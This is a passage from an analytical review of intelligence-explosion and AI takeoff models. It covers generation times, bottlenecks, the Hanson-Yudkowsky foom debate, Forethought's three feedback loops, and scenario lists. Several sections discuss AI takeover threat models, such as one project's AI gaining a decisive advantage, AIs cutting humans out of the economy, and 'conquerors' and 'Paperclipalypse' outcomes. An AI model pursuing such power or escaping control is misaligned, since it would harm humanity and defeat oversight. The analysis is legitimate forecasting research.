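Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f gives the gain from one round. Take f(A) = A², which would be singular in the continuous version, and start from 1. Capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. These numbers grow doubly exponentially, but each of them is finite. If every round takes a year, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so the curve never becomes vertical. The same holds for any other f, however steep.

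A singularity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of the nth round its generation time, Tₙ, and proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains in capability, added over all the rounds, have an infinite sum.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never passes a fixed limit, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry capability past every level.

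Both conditions must hold, no matter how easily one of them is met. If the nth round lasts 1/n years, more than 10,000 rounds finish in the first ten years, but the total time for all rounds is infinite, so there is no singularity however much capability each round adds. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

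Suppose capability doubles each round, and the first four rounds take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. After 3.75 years, capability is 16 times its starting level. If each round keeps taking half as long as the last, all the remaining rounds fit into the next 0.25 years and capability becomes infinite at year 4. If no round can take less than 0.25 years, capability is only 32 times its starting level at year 4, and 4,096 times at year 5.75, after 12 rounds in total. It keeps doubling every 0.25 years, so growth is exponential and capability never becomes infinite.

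Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI system might redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but that loop should soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Better methods of training a new model take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He concludes that strong feedback should normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, even though such growth is a curiosity in the continuous equations.

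He also sketches a plausible course of events that passes through several classes. Human researchers first produce exponential progress. Automation then shortens the rounds, and growth is faster than exponential until the rounds reach their minimum length. After that, progress is exponential again at machine speed, and finally it saturates. A single class would leave out most of this sequence, so it is better to classify each phase separately.

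The result also means that accelerating growth is not enough to show that a singularity has begun. If a measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, though many people would take those first months for the start of a singularity. Shrinking doubling times don't prove it either, because larger gains per round can shorten them while the rounds stay the same length. In the example above, nobody could have distinguished the two versions from the curve alone before year 3.75. They would have needed to know the minimum generation time, which is why Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

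### Can the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth would then accelerate long enough to take it orders of magnitude further. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim that strong starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Extending a growth curve can mislead. A well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 implied that world population would be infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

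Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt, the first being that good ideas are getting harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

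That is true, but it doesn't settle whether growth accelerates. The number of researchers matters as well, and a better AI system may amount to a larger research staff. The economist Charles Jones's standard equation for the growth of ideas includes both effects:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A is the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, L grows in proportion to A. The total exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular if λ is greater than β, so progress can accelerate even while ideas keep getting harder to find.

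Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law illustrate this. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their output would have doubled with each doubling of chip speed, which would have far outweighed the extra difficulty. As in the forecast for 2099, the two would balance only if the required effort doubled each time. The calculation leaves out duplicated work and the time it takes to build factories, but it suggests that the growing difficulty of finding ideas is not the main obstacle in this case.

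*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments about economic growth and judges it very unlikely that unexpectedly hard research would block an explosion, partly because its argument from the cost of computation works even if AI does not affect the rate of technological improvement. The paper does not directly answer Thorstad, who sets aside economic versions of the hypothesis as weaker claims that deserve separate consideration.

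Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research includes manufacturing, experiments and energy supply, and some of these may resist acceleration. In Ord's terms, such a bottleneck sets a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth. But Thorstad overstates his case when he writes that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion, since his own example permits a tenfold speed-up. Ord notes that research at ten times the present pace would produce a decade of human progress every year, and he regards that as dangerous whatever the shape of the growth curve.

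*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models bottlenecks explicitly by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks. With computers and human staff held constant, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the amount of research that the human-only tasks allow.

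From data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 doublings and the return on efficiency at 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress have an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result a great deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly calls the evidence on returns to software research mixed, but says they could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

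Tadepalli's 49 percent is not the probability of a real singularity. His equations are continuous, and any sustained acceleration in them leads to infinity. Ord shows that this equivalence is an artefact. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion that is possible in the model.

Another dispute is about whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have written a reply to critics of the singularity hypothesis, announced in *rebooting the singularity*. Their model treats doubling effective computing power as doubling the number of researchers. A commenter objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining copies of one talented engineer.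 The copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that hires more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies would add output almost in proportion, but replied that a company staffed entirely by copies would share one person's blind spots, so the benefit would shrink as their number grew. Both effects seem real, and they change λ in opposite directions, but an explosion would need very large numbers of copies, which is the case the commenter's objection concerns.

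Thorstad also cites physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and energy and money are finite too. Few of his opponents deny that such limits must end growth, but the limits don't imply that growth must end before machines are far beyond human ability.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise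 in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The evidence from weather forecasts is stronger because their errors are measured in ordinary physical units.

Thorstad applies the same demand for sustained growth to his opponents' arguments. To support the claim that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, the philosopher David Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Bostrom relied on a steady doubling of AI capability with constant research effort, but the effort behind Moore's law had not been constant.

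These criticisms are sound, and they apply to both sides. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can't establish or rule out a singularity, because slow growth can speed up later and fast growth can slow down. Tadepalli has to assume that recent returns continue indefinitely, and Thorstad has to assume that the decline in research productivity will continue when AI does the research. The minimum generation time makes the case against singular growth strong, but the case against a long and very fast acceleration is much weaker. In their reply, Davidson and Kirk-Giannini argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety.

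### What a growth curve leaves out

A curve describes whatever A measures, and that may not be intelligence. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on some kind of task, A becomes infinite, although its success rate has merely reached 100 percent. Ord compares this to singularities in physics that disappear when the coordinates are changed. He sees a similar problem in a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. That length could become infinite for routine computer work while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

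A measure can also hide infinite growth. Jafari and colleagues propose an index based on how far a system's errors are above the lowest achievable level. Errors cannot fall below that level, so the index has a maximum and could never show the infinite growth their theorems describe. Switching from a measure to its logarithm matters less. It can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but Ord proves that a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on the other, at the same date.

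The shape of a curve is also a poor guide to how much time people would have. In the examples above, a singular curve with r = 1.01 takes 1,000 years to blow up, while a curve with a minimum generation time never blows up but multiplies capability by 16 every year. A government would have more reason to prepare for the second. Nor does the curve show what drives the growth, which could be better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. It doesn't show whose systems are growing either. If a single company's AI improved 4,096-fold in under six years while everyone else's stood still, that company might be able to dictate terms to the world. The graph would look the same if every company's AI improved by that amount, but none of them would have gained an advantage over the others.

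## Sorting scenarios by speed, driver and concentration of power

Writers on AI often sort takeoffs into "fast" and "slow", but these words have several meanings, and a takeoff can be fast in one sense and slow in another. The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects these meanings because people who argued for one kind of takeoff often meant something different from what the post's author had assumed.

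### Competing definitions of speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the calendar time a system takes to go from roughly human level to vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A takeoff is fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and researchers time to test each stronger system before building the next.

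The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for similar breaks in history, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

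Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or "foom", combines speed with a large lead over everyone else. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he says that "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that the system ends up far smarter than anything else. People usually associate Hanson with slow takeoff, although he thinks AI could make the economy double every few months. His takeoff is slow only in the sense that no single project leaves the rest of the world behind.

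These definitions can classify the same history differently. In a hypothetical example, human workers start by producing 100 units a year, and their output grows by 3 percent annually. AI systems that can do the same work start at 1.4 units a year and triple their output annually, the growth rate used in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since last year |
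|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.5 | 118.6 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.5 | 146.8 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 112.6 | 225.1 | 53% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 337.7 | 453.6 | 102% |

Suppose total output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth. Christiano's test counts this takeoff as slow. Suppose also that all AI systems are specialised until the end of year 4, when one company builds a general system about as capable as a person, and over a weekend it becomes vastly more intelligent than humanity. The takeoff is still slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling has already happened, but it is fast by Bostrom's definition and hard by Yudkowsky's. If every major AI company had made the same leap that weekend, the takeoff would still be fast by Bostrom's definition, but no company would have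 pulled ahead of the others.

A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Laws might keep AI out of most of the economy for twenty years while laboratories slowly took it from human level to superintelligence. If governments then repealed the laws, output might double within a year.

Each measure also has a weakness. Bostrom's measure requires a moment when AI reaches human level, but AI will probably surpass people in some abilities long before others. Tobias Baumann therefore suggested tracking the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. He added that the relevant time might be "political time", which adjusts for the pace of social change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates why this adjustment matters with a thought experiment in which the past century is compressed into ten years.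 The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Christiano's test depends on how widely people use AI, so a laboratory could lose control of a dangerous system before output changed. The test also leaves out the possibility that output never doubles in a single year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

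### Continuity and locality

A takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows the path people would have predicted from past progress. The researcher Katja Grace measures breaks from that path in years of progress at the previous rate. If scores on a test had been rising by ten points a year and a new system scored fifty points above the trend, that would be a five-year discontinuity.

A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reviews Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. A discontinuous takeoff can also be slow overall, for example if AI makes ten years of progress in a day and then hardly improves for decades.

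Whether a change counts as continuous depends on which trend you extend. Economic growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than someone extrapolating from the eighteenth would have predicted, but it fits Hanson's longer sequence of growth modes fairly well.

Locality concerns how much one project's progress depends on everyone else. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a collection of specialised services, describes a range from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. A takeoff could be continuous and local if one company stayed slightly ahead at every stage and then turned its small lead into a large one. It could be abrupt and global if every developer learned the same trick from one publication.

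A local takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future kind of AI will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. One small team could finish that much work before anyone else noticed, even if AI did none of it. *Foom & Doom 1* calls this belief unusual and admits that language models have developed very differently. In *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

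### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about locality in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson expected the world economy to take several years to move into another, faster growth mode. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. In 2011 they debated in person the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

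Yudkowsky argued mainly that self-improving AI would break with all earlier history. Evolution produced better and better animals but hardly improved its own methods, and people then produced better science and tools with brains that stayed the same. An AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to make improvements, so its gains would compound. He also thought these gains would stay within the project that made them. The AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned, and he expected trading improvements to their code to be just as hard.

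Hanson argued that innovation comes mostly from many small insights spread across many people. He imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to build better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed something like this in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team anticipated much of the future of computing before anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without coming close to dominating any industry.

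Hanson thought AI would follow the same pattern if its progress depended more on accumulated "content" than on "architecture", the basic design of a system. Companies with similar architectures could share content, and none would get far ahead. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would improve it only about a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude. He estimated that an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to able to take over the world.

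Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because better tools did not give his team better brains. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point. He thought it would then have to grow by two to six orders of magnitude, rather than twenty in a week, to develop molecular nanotechnology, which would let it improve much further. His core argument would still hold even if the whole foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

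Hanson also objected to the argument from self-improvement because dozens of things in an economy speed each other up, yet together they usually produce steady exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily produce explosive growth on paper. He trusted ideas that growth economists had tested for decades more than Yudkowsky's new ones. Yudkowsky replied that economists had never had to apply those ideas to minds that think faster than people. In Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers, the workers became cheaper over time but never faster.

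Yudkowsky and Hanson both relied on thin evidence. Yudkowsky observed that AI projects shared little, but this was in 2008 and might not hold later. Engelbart is a single case, and the wider history Hanson cited is mixed. Early humans displaced nearly all their rivals, while farming spread about half through conquest and half because neighbours copied it or intermarried with farmers. The pioneers of industry gained a smaller advantage still. Hanson thought the advantage had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily. If so, whether AI takes off locally depends on how quickly rivals can copy an improvement, which outsiders can at least try to observe.

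Late in the debate, Yudkowsky argued that many AIs advancing together might be as dangerous as one. Humans would be like a country that could not adopt any new technology, and the AIs would gain by cutting them out of the economy. Hanson replied that cutting humans out would threaten the institutions, such as property rights, that the AIs relied on to keep the peace among themselves.

### Three feedback loops

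Yudkowsky's foom runs mainly on software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill point out that AI could also improve itself through the chips it runs on. They describe three feedback loops:

- *Software*: AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use a trained model. The main delay is the three months or so it takes to train a new leading model, though some improvements to existing models take only days.
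- *Chip technology*: AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print enough chips to matter, which takes many months.
- *Chip production*: AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Building a chip factory takes years.

AI is expected to take over software research first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have the data they need to automate it. Chip research is mostly virtual too, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and engineers have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

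Earlier loops keep running when later ones start, so the authors distinguish three types of explosion. A *software* explosion needs only the first loop, an *AI-technology* explosion needs the first two, and a *full-stack* explosion needs all three. They measure how far each could go in effective compute, which counts a gain in software efficiency as if it were extra computing power.

| Type | Slowest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
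|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Many months | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | Years | About 90% | 10^23 times, or 10^32 using all the Sun's energy |

The percentages apply after AI has taken over the relevant work, and they assume neither regulation nor conflict interferes. They are based on estimates of whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, the cited estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar.

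The growth limits are much less certain. The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude for software assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 operations to train, while a person uses about 10^24 to learn. Reaching human efficiency would account for five of the twelve. The other seven are a guess about how far software could improve on the human brain. If the recent relation between effective compute and ability continues, this trillionfold increase would amount to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so it may be less dramatic than it sounds.

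Because every loop contains delays, the authors think a takeoff is unlikely to be extremely sudden. They describe three plausible courses:

- *Gradual*: software and chip research are too weak to accelerate by themselves. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of progress in 2020–2024, but effective compute eventually doubles within months or less.
- *Bumpy*: a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude. The chip loops later start another acceleration, slowly at first.
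- *Rapid*: software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in designing and making chips, so the later explosions start quickly.

In the bumpy case, the takeoff is fast, then slow, then fast again, so no single speed label describes it. According to the paper, strategists have paid too little attention to this case and the gradual one. In both, significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

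### Who would gain power

Forethought bases its argument about power on what each explosion needs. A software explosion needs only existing chips and good algorithms, so whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms has the advantage. It is most likely to happen in the United States, and power could end up with one country or even one company. An AI-technology explosion would also need the chip industry, which would give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, construction and energy as well. China and the Gulf states could play a large part in it, because they can build quickly and have more permissive rules. Forethought adds that authoritarian governments might also be able to keep savings rates higher.

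Speed can concentrate power too. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If effective compute doubles every three months, roughly the recent rate, the leader has four times as much as the rival. If it doubled every week, six months would allow 26 doublings, and the leader would have about 67 million times as much. Once progress reached a ceiling, the rival would catch up within six months, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the rival.

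One type of explosion can also follow another, which weakens the link between a full-stack explosion and widely shared power. In the rapid case, one company might gain enough power from the software explosion to dictate terms to the owners of mines and factories. Power would then stay concentrated even though the later stages needed much of the world's industry. But if several companies began with similar chips and quickly copied each other's algorithms, even a software explosion might not produce a single winner.

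Governments could change the distribution of power in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Spreading the supply chain would do little to limit a software explosion, because it needs no new chips. In that case, the location and ownership of existing data centres would matter more.

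### Would experiments hold back a software explosion?

AI research needs researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed the same. If each new idea needed a large experiment, most of those researchers would be waiting for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, more careful thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops extra researchers from helping, and if it is 0 they don't help at all without more experiments. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and research labour increases a thousandfold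 while computing power stays fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, effective research effort then changes as follows:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330 times |
| 1 | About 32 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If σ is above 1, a software explosion needs only the condition from Jones's equation, that research effort counts for more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can accelerate without limit only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier. If that were true, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

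They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how much the companies shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper relative to staff. Counting raw computing power, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes a software explosion plausible. They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would rule out a software explosion unless ideas got easier to find.

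Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate's model were right.

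The main difference between the two models is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that AI researchers will be no better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests, which may well be false.

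Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the whole loop instead. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

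The loop is therefore too weak now but might become strong enough. Even if the figure rises, experiments could still be important, because companies have kept adding computing power while their AI systems improved, and a shortage would appear only when AI labour grew much faster than the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental computing power as one of several possible bottlenecks. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, which would provide the data that Whitfill and Wu lacked.

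If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, a software explosion might never start, or might end early as in the bumpy case. The AI-technology and full-stack types would still be possible, because both give researchers more computing power for experiments.

### Which questions can serve as axes

A question makes a useful axis only if its answer leaves the answers to the other questions open. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* provides a rough test by comparing five writers' views on four questions. One of the five is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

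| Writer | Major changes before AI reaches a critical level? | Intelligence explosion? | One project suddenly far ahead? | One project gains a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Each of the five writers gives opposite answers to the first and third questions, so one of the questions is redundant for this group. This is partly because the page defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which mixes continuity with locality. If many companies made the same sudden leap together, the answer to both questions could be no.

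Kokotajlo's row shows why the question about a decisive advantage must be asked separately. A project could win without a sudden jump, by steadily turning a small lead into a large one. The page's author wonders how stable this combination is, since a project with a decisive advantage could probably produce a jump soon afterwards. Even so, a steady win and a sudden one would give the world different amounts of warning.

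Three questions seem independent enough to sort scenarios by: how much the world changes before the most powerful systems arrive, which feedback loop drives the takeoff, and how far one project gets ahead of the others. Calendar speed is a weaker fourth criterion because it depends heavily on the driver. A takeoff that has to wait for new chip factories cannot happen over a weekend, although it could become very fast after years of construction. The driver has a looser effect on who gains power. Several companies might share a software explosion, and a government that controlled an entire supply chain might keep a full-stack explosion to itself.

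The question about one project's lead also needs more than two answers. A commenter on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* separated a takeoff in which several systems advance without competing from one in which they compete for resources. The commenter feared that this competition might leave very little for humanity, even if no system ever defeated the others.

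## Arranging scenarios in lists and branching trees

The simplest arrangement is a flat list, which can hold futures that have nothing in common and lets anyone add an entry without changing the others. *60+ Possible Futures* offered to add any scenario that did not substantially overlap with an existing one and had, in the author's estimate, at least a 0.01 percent chance of happening. As many as 10,000 mutually exclusive scenarios could pass that test. But a list doesn't show how its entries differ, whether two of them could happen together, or which scenarios are missing.

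### Three lists of resulting worlds

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. They differ in the level of technological and economic development over time. Civilisation may drop to nothing, keep falling and recovering within the range that Bostrom calls the human condition, level off within that range, or rise above it. A singularity and a slow climb over many centuries would both take civilisation above that range, so both belong to the posthumanity family.

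The four families cover nearly every course that development could take. The main exception is a collapse that people survive but never recover from, though Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible example. Extinction and posthumanity would overlap if people turned into a new species, because *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct. Bostrom treats this case as posthumanity and discusses extinction only as dying out without a successor.

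The families exclude one another only as of a particular date, so someone using Bostrom's list has to pick one, such as the year 3000, before asking which entry came true. A civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering could eventually die out or become posthuman. If each cycle had a 5 percent chance of ending in one of those ways, the pattern would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 cycles. Bostrom therefore considers recurrent collapse less likely the further ahead one looks.

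Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises Tegmark's twelve outcomes in a sentence or two each. They include "uploads", which are human minds running as software. The website Innovation Vista, in a summary of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, sorts the twelve into three groups:

- *Superintelligence coexists with people.* Property rights keep the peace between humans, uploads and AIs (libertarian utopia). An AI runs society strictly and most people approve (benevolent dictator), or it hides and leaves people feeling in control (protector god). People confine the AI and use it (enslaved god), or the AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals (zookeeper).
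- *Something prevents superintelligence.* An AI exists only to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence (gatekeeper). People abolish property and guarantee everyone an income (egalitarian utopia), a surveillance state bans the research (1984), or society returns to a life without modern technology (reversion).
- *Humanity dies out.* AI gets rid of people (conquerors), AI replaces them but they regard it as a worthy heir (descendants), or they destroy themselves before building it (self-destruction).

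The list separates these outcomes by several criteria at once, including who holds power, who owns property and how people feel about the arrangement. If the subjects of a benevolent dictator came to resent it, their world would look much like the zookeeper's, even if the AI had changed nothing. Two entries could also be true together, because the gatekeeper is a superintelligence that only prevents a second one, and it might watch over an egalitarian utopia. The list has no entry for a world in which researchers keep trying to build superintelligence and fail because it is too hard.

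*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, divides scenarios first by how much AI changes the world and then by whether people benefit. In *AI-Fizzle*, progress soon stalls. In *Futurama* and *AI-Dystopia*, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, which reduces poverty in *Futurama* but leads to mass surveillance and job losses in *AI-Dystopia*. In the last two scenarios, AI no longer needs people to improve, and it looks after them in *Singularia* but causes their extinction in *Paperclipalypse*.

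Aaronson and Barak modelled their list on five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995 for complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another. Aaronson and Barak chose extremes instead, and they say that the real future could mix these worlds, move from one to another, or match none of them. They add that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

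In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where a future in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia for anyone who would love it, AI-Dystopia for anyone who would hate it, and Futurama for everyone else. So two people could agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently. The five worlds are more useful for showing that policies depend on assumptions. In Futurama, regulators would mainly try to keep AI from concentrating power. Aaronson and Barak think that under Paperclipalypse's assumptions, anything short of a worldwide ban enforced by armies might at best delay the end by a few years.

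### Wei Dai's outline

The five worlds already form a small tree, because the question of whether people benefit comes after the question of how much AI changes. Wei Dai's *Outline of possible Singularity scenarios (that are not completely disastrous)*, from 2011, has several more levels. Dai imagined looking into the future, picking out the histories in which humanity or human values had survived the singularity in some form, and then going back to see how each had happened. His outline has four main branches, the last of which he added later:

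- *Uploading first.*
  - The uploads become superintelligent, by modifying themselves or building friendly AI, and then take over the world.
  - They take over the world as a "superorganism", and then improve themselves or build friendly AI at leisure. Dai later added that they might stay as they are.
  - They compete with one another. Dai first described this as a world without a singleton, and later added that a singleton or an AI intelligence explosion might follow.
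- *Intelligence amplification first.*
  - A government clones a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.
  - Parents gradually improve their children's genes.
  - People take drugs that raise intelligence.
  - People connect their brains directly to computers.
  - After any of these comes the question of whether uploading or code is next.
- *Code first.* People write an AI from scratch. The outline then covers the size of the project, how secret it is, whether its makers planned the good outcome, and whether the takeoff is local or competitive.
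- *Amplification and AI develop together.*

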